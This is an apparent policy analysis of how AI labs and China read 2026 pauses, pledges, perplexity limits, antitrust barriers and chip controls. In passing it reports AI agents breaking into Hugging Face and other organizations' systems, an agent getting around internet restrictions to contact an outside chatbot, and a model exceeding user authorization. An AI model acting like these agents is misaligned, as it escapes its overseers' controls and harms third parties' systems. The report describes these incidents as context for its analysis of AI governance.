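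NIPP (2026), an American think tank, expects Beijing to sign limits on AI with the intention of breaking them. It argues that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This objection is strongest against a treaty that American law makes hard to leave. China would have less time to benefit from breaching a pause that Washington can end within days, but only if someone discovers the breach.

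Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Better monitoring would not solve this problem. If both sides simply stop, the follower stays behind, so mutual restraint is worth less to it than to the leader. A follower that values restraint half as much as the leader does will cheat for half the gain. Goldstein and Salib think Washington must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. That could make refusal worse for China, but an offer backed by such a threat would give Beijing little evidence of American goodwill. The leader could instead accept stricter limits than the follower and let the gap narrow, which would make the deal more attractive to China but harder to defend in Washington.

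## How have competing laboratories reacted to one another's restraint?

AI companies held back training or releases several times in 2026, but none publicly offered to keep doing so for as long as its rivals also held back. Each company gave its own reason and decided how long to hold back. Rivals had no condition to meet, so they had to judge each decision by its circumstances and the company's past behavior.

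### Promises made before the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. No leading laboratory paused. That April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early version of the letter rather than to agree to its request.

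Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that March, which released its first chatbot in November. Stability AI released a language model within weeks of the letter. Neither company broke the letter's terms, because their models were weaker than GPT-4. But a pause on stronger models would mostly have stopped OpenAI while Musk and Mostaque caught up. OpenAI could learn little from their signatures, since a competitor that only wanted to overtake it would have signed too.

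Amodei (2026) still dismissed the 2023 proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the dangers researchers needed to study. He compared studying those dangers in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

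The old pledge bound Anthropic only to the extent that changing the policy would hurt the company, and the damage seems to have been small, since its revenue kept growing rapidly. But revenue reflects customers' reactions rather than rivals', and in Takei's experiment a broken commitment mainly damaged belief in later commitments. Although Anthropic openly changed its rule before acting against the old one, OpenAI now has good reason to discount any pledge that Anthropic can rewrite by itself.

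The exception for close competition also lifts the promise to pause when a rival might most want it kept. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks on Epoch's index. If both companies had followed the new rule, neither would have had to pause.

### The first pauses, in August

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, six days later.

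On 31 August, Anthropic described a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Competitors therefore saw both companies pause some work and release a flagship model within a week of announcing the pause or resuming the work.

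Anthropic's post came 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, which could suggest it was following OpenAI's example. But Anthropic had its own reason to stop, having disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). OpenAI had less to lose by slowing down at that time. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI had slowed its training that month, it could have used the chips to serve customers it was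 turning away.

Amodei published his essay the next day. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even a rival that believed him would still have expected Anthropic to keep training.

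Altman and Musk replied quickly. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators as well, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything, much like his signature in 2023. Altman's promise was more specific, and rivals can check whether he keeps it. Keeping it would also make later restraint at OpenAI easier to verify.

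Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security. A company can hold back one model and oppose a joint slowdown without contradicting itself. Competitors also have more reason to believe Zuckerberg's refusal than the others' agreement, because a refusal gives them no reason to relax.

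By the end of September, the idea of outside checks had spread through the industry, at least in written commitments. On the 29th, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is not enforceable in court.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as work in which those models used tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

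Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorized it to do.

OpenAI has not publicly said whether or when the September pause ended. It had promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, refers to the pause in the past tense but gives no end date. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report on the post, says it is unclear whether the pause continues.

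OpenAI has probably resumed some of the paused work. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would normally test a new flagship model and let it use tools before a release. The pause covered both activities. But OpenAI might have finished much of the training before 25 September, so the release does not show that large training runs have restarted.

A competitor can't tell whether OpenAI gave up two weeks of training or two months. Because the length of a pause distinguishes a restrained developer from an exploiting one, OpenAI loses much of the credit a long pause could have earned.

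Google kept releasing models throughout OpenAI's pause. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic also released models in September and November. Neither company held back these products in response to the pause, though release dates are weak evidence about training.

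### A limit that all laboratories could share

On 22 November OpenAI tried a different kind of restraint. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies normally keep secret and proposed using them to set common limits (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists logarithms of perplexity for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects more large jumps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%. The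 next jumps would come at about 50%.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying within an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Such a limit would be easier to state than "slow down", but developers would first have to agree on how to measure it.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers Anthropic's average error per token. For example, two equally good models might make a total error of 76 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, it scores 0.76. If the other splits it into 110, it scores 0.69 and appears to have reached the range where OpenAI expects the next jumps.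 A limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first, so Anthropic might suspect that OpenAI had chosen the measure for that reason.

Measuring the error per character instead of per token would fix this, but other problems would remain. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists some of them, including that developers use different test data and that training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer that wanted to exploit the agreement could stop at the agreed limit and still get ahead by improving its model's reasoning.

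OpenAI made a concession by publishing the figures, which Pachocki acknowledged give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI can't reverse the disclosure as it could a pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wrote that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

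The figures might also have helped OpenAI by impressing recruits and investors, in which case a company that meant to exploit its rivals' restraint could have published them too. Outsiders can't check them, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code. The next day, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no comparable figures from other laboratories were available. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal, but a lack of agreement after only a day or two doesn't mean much.

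### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's post

Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) discussed it in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

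Anthropic may have conceded more by reassigning staff than by delaying the pretraining of its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments were continuing and would make up some, but not all, of the lost time.

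A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's post. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could be relaxed as safety techniques improved, and wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. In his essay, Amodei also asked for a rule against training models past certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. The two companies largely agreed on thresholds, but Amodei wanted Congress to make them law, while OpenAI's post, as Webtekno points out, proposed no means of enforcement.

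OpenAI's post does not mention Anthropic's delay or announce a new one. After three months of pauses and pledges, OpenAI still complains in it of having to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is the most direct public evidence of how one laboratory sees the others' restraint. OpenAI might have exaggerated its ignorance to strengthen the case for common standards, but it had little reason to pretend to trust its rivals less than it did.

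### What the companies matched

| Act | Stated reason | Length | Cost to the company | Closest response from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Risks from stronger models | Six months proposed | None for signing | No leading laboratory stopped |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Not disclosed | Anthropic paused some work, after incidents of its own |
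| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, August | Its models' behavior and security | Several weeks | Not disclosed | None tied to it |
| Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, 12 September | To let outsiders check its safety work | Ongoing | Loss of secrecy | OpenAI promised the same transparency |
| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed by 15 September | Safety and security | Not disclosed | Later release | None tied to it |
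| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, by 25 September | Agents evading controls | No end date announced | "Real", according to OpenAI, but without a figure | Google and Anthropic continued to release models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | It exceeded its authority in tests | The October release did not happen | A missed release | Google announced Argon two days later |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity figures, 22 November | To help set common limits | Permanent | Rivals know more about its position | Similar words about thresholds, but no known figures |
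| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Possibly billions of dollars, or much less | OpenAI published similar words the same day |

Only Anthropic's August pause looks like a response in kind to a rival's restraint, and even that could be a coincidence. Anthropic described two pauses in the roughly 22 weeks between July and November. Four of those weeks fell within two weeks after an OpenAI pause, of which there were also two. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, there would have been about a 33% chance that at least one of its pauses fell in those four weeks.

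Anthropic might also have delayed its next model in response to OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic's October prospectus already mentioned a delay, so the company had decided on one within about five weeks of that pause. But Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own need for better security and alignment and did not present it as a response to OpenAI.

Amodei has a different theory of how restraint spreads, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice because they want to recruit the same people. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. OpenAI doesn't have to trust Anthropic for this to work, as long as it worries about losing staff.

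OpenAI quickly matched the promise on evaluators, which fits the theory that laboratories copy one another's restraint to attract recruits. The promise would appeal to recruits without changing OpenAI's training schedule. Under this theory, a company has less reason to copy a long pause, which might drive away people who want to build the best models. Mowshowitz doubts that competition for recruits works well even for smaller steps, since candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic and so mislead its competitors about what matters. He also objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front to influence others, pushes them to build more powerful models sooner.

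### Forced pauses and voluntary ones

An invented example shows how much the reason for a pause matters. Suppose a rival is 40% confident, before any pause, that a developer is restrained. After a serious incident, the rival expects 95% of restrained developers and 85% of exploiting ones to pause, because both need to repair their systems. Without an incident, it expects only 30% of restrained developers and 10% of exploiting ones to pause.

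| Situation | Confidence after a pause | Confidence if the developer carries on |
|---|---|---|
| After a serious incident | 43% | 18% |
| Without an incident | 67% | 34% |

By this reasoning, OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped their controls should barely have reassured anyone, though continuing without a pause would have been alarming. Google's releases should also have changed its rivals' opinions little if Google had no comparable incident.

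Competitors can still learn something from a forced pause if it stops more work than the repair requires. In September, OpenAI stopped one faulty training run and then stopped far more work on its most capable models. The wider pause was partly voluntary if the fault affected only that run, but OpenAI had to stop the other runs if they all used the same internet controls. Its engineers would know which was the case, but a competitor probably would not.

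Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a voluntary pause, because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. But the company had experienced several incidents that year, and in September Amodei had urged every developer to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The delay may have been more a late reaction to the summer's frightening events than a free choice.

Rivals can also infer little from one of Anthropic's reasons for the delay, protecting its weights from theft. A developer exploiting others' restraint would want that protection at least as much as a restrained one, because a stolen model would help its competitors catch up. The transfer of staff from training to safety is better evidence of restraint, provided that they don't work on making models more capable there.

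### What the costs reveal

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company badly. If holding back makes a company more valuable, even a developer that would otherwise exploit its rivals' restraint will hold back too.

The rise in Anthropic's shares is already weak evidence because of the earlier disclosure in the prospectus and the index funds' purchases that day. The essay also gave shareholders good news, as Amodei wrote that Claude had made it faster for Anthropic to build its own software to replace products it had been buying. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as investors noticed this passage. The passage may well have raised Anthropic's shares.

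The delay may have cost Anthropic too little to show in its share price. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling only part of its shares, so even a $3 billion loss would be less than 4% of its value, and the share price can move by 16% in a day. The rise in price also doesn't measure how much time Anthropic lost to OpenAI, which a competitor may care about more than money.

OpenAI's claim of a "real competitive cost" is weak evidence, because a company exploiting the pause would say the same even if it had lost nothing. The claim has some support, since Google released several models while OpenAI shelved its October release. But OpenAI had been short of computing power for its customers in September, so it could have earned money from any chips the pause freed. It has not published how many chips stood idle, how much it earned from the others, or how far the pause delayed its next model.

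Competitors also judge such claims by a company's earlier behavior. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it doesn't always. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Why rivals can't simply sign an agreement

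American companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by agreeing to pause together, but antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including most that fix prices or limit output. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

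Companies often set technical standards together, so an agreement on how to test models for dangerous abilities would probably survive an antitrust challenge. An agreement not to train models above a certain level looks more like a limit on output. No court has ruled on one, so lawyers can only guess how courts would treat it.

Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and held that such an argument should be made to Congress. AI companies that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

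Agreements about the pace of technology have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made products worse for the public, whereas a joint AI pause would aim to make them safer. But the cases show that companies can break competition law without discussing prices.

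Antitrust law lets a company pause on its own or copy a competitor's pause, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. Publicly offering to pause if a competitor does is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, told investors that it would stop fighting for its main rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise return to low prices. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A laboratory that announced "we will stop training if you do" would be making much the same offer, though about research rather than prices.

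Antitrust law discourages some of the more convincing forms of restraint. If two laboratories each promised to pay the other a large sum for restarting early, their pauses would be harder to reverse, but they would also have a written agreement between competitors to limit their work. The announcements of 2026 avoid this problem because each company acts alone and can change its mind.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Companies can legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and once Congress passes one, they can obey it without an agreement among themselves. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate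 medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it also lets a company call for one knowing it will not have to carry it out. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Asking takes little effort and would not prove that a company was sincere, but its lawyers would have to specify in writing which training it was willing to stop, for how long, and what would allow it to start again.

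## How has China read American calls for restraint?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 urged AI companies to slow down, but also urged Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Chinese officials, journalists and scholars began replying within two days, and they had to interpret both requests together.

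### What the ministries said

Asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report, presents this as criticism of the American executives' calls. But Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that Guo did not directly address the proposals for a slowdown.

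Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published two accounts of what Guo was responding to. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published on 16 September, described him as responding to the "slow down" narrative. Two days later, the newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reported that he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. If the later account is right, the ministry was objecting to Amodei's description of China and may have had no position on the slowdown.

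According to Stan, China's commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan took the remark from a Global Times report of 14 September. The Bloomberg and Forbes articles mention only the Foreign Ministry, as does Qi's article in Global Times, so the remark might belong to one of the researchers in that report. The commerce ministry handles disputes over chip exports, so if it did comment, Beijing was treating a company's essay as part of American trade policy.

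### What state media and scholars said

China Daily, another state newspaper, was much more direct, calling the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" in an editorial on 14 September. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims the newspaper saw behind it: to slow China's progress, win friendlier policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. The editorial also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone and welcomed the talks planned for later that month.

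Global Times had published a commentary a day earlier. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Forbes BiH reports that Global Times described Amodei's plan as one in which America first strangles Chinese development to widen the gap, then offers conditional talks on slowing down.

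Most of the Chinese scholars who appeared in the press that month were speaking to Global Times, a state newspaper that had little reason to print anyone who trusted Anthropic. Their comments show which arguments the newspaper found useful, and may not represent Chinese experts in general. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a longer and drier analysis, had come out in June. It examined Anthropic's earlier proposal that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or stop together, with checks on whether they had done so.

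### The companies were still expanding

Global Times argued that Anthropic was not behaving like a company that believed in slowing down. As evidence it listed computing contracts worth more than $180 billion with Lambda, Nscale and Amazon, and payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before Altman endorsed the slowdown. Fudan's analysts noticed the same pattern in June, when Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after proposing a joint pause. They wrote that the company had offered only a "vague willingness" to take part.

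This cheap-talk objection was a fair reply to the essay. Publishing the essay required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic, so a company that planned to exploit its rivals' restraint could have published it too. The contracts are weaker evidence because they are also consistent with a short pause. Both companies had paused some training in August, but each had released a flagship model by early September, so Chinese readers could easily have missed the pauses or dismissed them.

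Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. Anthropic's plans to sell shares had become public the day before the essay appeared. A company with that motive would gain from calling for restraint even if no rival believed the call. Fudan's analysts had made a similar point about Anthropic's June call for a joint pause, which came three days after the company confidentially filed for the share sale. But the sale took months to prepare, and Anthropic publishes so much about safety that some of it was bound to appear near a step in the sale.

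Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan, argued that common rules might slow the leading companies' competitors more than the leaders themselves, because large companies can absorb the expense of safety tests and audits while smaller ones struggle. A leader that proposes such rules is therefore not sacrificing anything. Liu's argument does not apply to a company that delays its own training, because the delay does not burden its competitors.

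### The chip controls as a second signal

Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, found Amodei's essay contradictory because Amodei expects to need China's cooperation eventually, yet wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models and openly hopes to widen the American lead.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. By that reasoning, a larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down.

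A pause that uses only the time gained from export controls leaves America's original lead intact. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and new export controls slow Chinese developers by four months. If the American companies then pause for four months, they are still six months ahead, and China has gained nothing to make up for the four months it lost. Without the controls, the same pause would have been a real concession because it would have cut the lead to two months.

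Chinese officials might instead treat the pause and the chip controls as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose they are 25% confident that the American side is restrained, and they think a restrained country is twice as likely as an exploiting one to pause and half as likely to tighten chip controls. The pause alone should raise their confidence to 40%, but the tighter controls would bring it back down to 25%.

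Even a restrained American government might want the controls, because it would fear falling behind during a pause. By reducing that risk, the controls make a long pause easier to sustain but less convincing to Beijing.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, heard from several people on a visit to Washington that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them could clearly say how large a lead would be enough. Qian doubts that the slowdown would ever follow. A Chinese official who heard the same would expect tighter controls and perhaps no slowdown after them.

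### Whether the companies could speak for Washington

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Qi reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium the next day on the grounds that the country would lose its edge over China.

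Amodei and Altman could make promises only for their own companies. A Chinese official who feared American power also had to consider the other laboratories and the US government, which said it intended to win the AI race.

No American government has yet paused its own AI work or ordered companies to stop training, though Washington has restricted who may use certain models, including two of Anthropic's in June 2026. China's reactions so far have been to companies, so they don't show how Beijing would interpret restraint by the American government.

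Some of the experts in Qi's article seem impossible to reassure in this way. They argued that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused both wanted to contain China. Even a government pause would not change the mind of someone who sees containment in both positions. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, complained to Qi that Americans always expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. Soviet officials made a similar assumption about American biological weapons, and Zhou's fellow experts may be making it about American AI laboratories.

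By November, Washington had acted on part of the essay. On the 16th, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. This time China's commerce ministry did comment, calling itself "strongly dissatisfied" and threatening countermeasures.

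No evidence shows that Amodei's essay led to the rule, and Washington had already been tightening chip controls for years. But an official in Beijing could see that Washington had done what Amodei asked on remote access to chips and rejected his request on speed.

The administration was also sending mixed signals about chips. Trump suggested that America might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, while Treasury Secretary Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict exports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks officials in Beijing realize that divisions within the administration are driving the latest controls. If so, they would also ask which faction had ordered an American pause and how long that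 faction would stay in charge.

### A danger that only the leader can see

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, focused his reply on computing power more than trust. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that Xu suggested American laboratories, with their enormous computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can perceive those risks too, though he also called for balancing development with risk management.

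Qian agreed with Xu's premise, telling the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is more advanced. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese laboratories took Xu's advice. Even so, Xu identified a real difficulty. When a developer pauses because its newest model frightened it, the developers behind it haven't seen the same evidence. They may doubt the danger exists, or hurry to catch up so they can study it themselves.

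The developer could reduce this problem by sharing what it found. In the Center for American Progress report on the September talks, Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET brief on costly signals, says she believes America could influence China greatly by honestly showing what its laboratories observe and how they respond. The center recommended opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, followed by questions from the Chinese side. Such a briefing would be more believable than a promise, because a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure by its own companies.

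### Talks between the governments

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. They scheduled the next exchange for November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted there, wondered whether the agreement's text defined an incident and who would handle reports on each side.

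A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could make a pause easier to interpret. If an American laboratory paused its training after an incident, Washington could use the channel to explain what had gone wrong and later to report that training had resumed. Chinese officials could then judge how much of the pause was for repairs and how much was voluntary.

Washington would have to learn of an AI incident itself before it could tell Beijing. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides their supervision among several agencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need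 to make major companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger for sharing a report would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not slow AI training in either country, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

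At the start of December, it was unclear whether the dialogue and the incident channel were operating. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The leaders' next chance to revive the plan was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

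Some American experts had expected little more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

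### After the delays

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post saying it had held back some of its work. This partly answered the September objection, because the companies were now reporting their own delays as well as recommending delays to others. Two days later, senior Chinese experts discussed the American calls at a forum in Hong Kong (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

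Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the forum that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it over one concern or another. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules. The speakers are researchers, though Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese leaders". Gao does, however, also sit on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy.

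In Kanchwala's account, neither man disputed that the American delays were real. Gao was discussing whether China should slow down, not whether Anthropic had, so his answer could have been the same even if he had trusted Amodei completely. Gong's remark about vested interests is closer to a judgment of the companies, and it suggests that he still doubted their motives despite the delays.

The forum is only weak evidence that real delays fail to persuade. Two days is a short time to change an opinion, and most of the people who had complained in September about the companies' expansion did not speak in Hong Kong. Outsiders also knew little about how much the delays had cost.

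Gao did support restricting systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. In his second essay, Amodei had asked for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. The two proposals overlap, since a system that builds its successor might also change its goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, added that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue thinks recursive self-improvement is already under way.

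### What Chinese officials may think in private

On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an updated framework for AI safety. According to The Straits Times, the framework described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, the danger that Amodei had stressed two days earlier, and warned that AI might develop faster than people can anticipate or control. Officials had presumably been drafting it long before Amodei's essay appeared, so at least some of them had come to share his worry independently.

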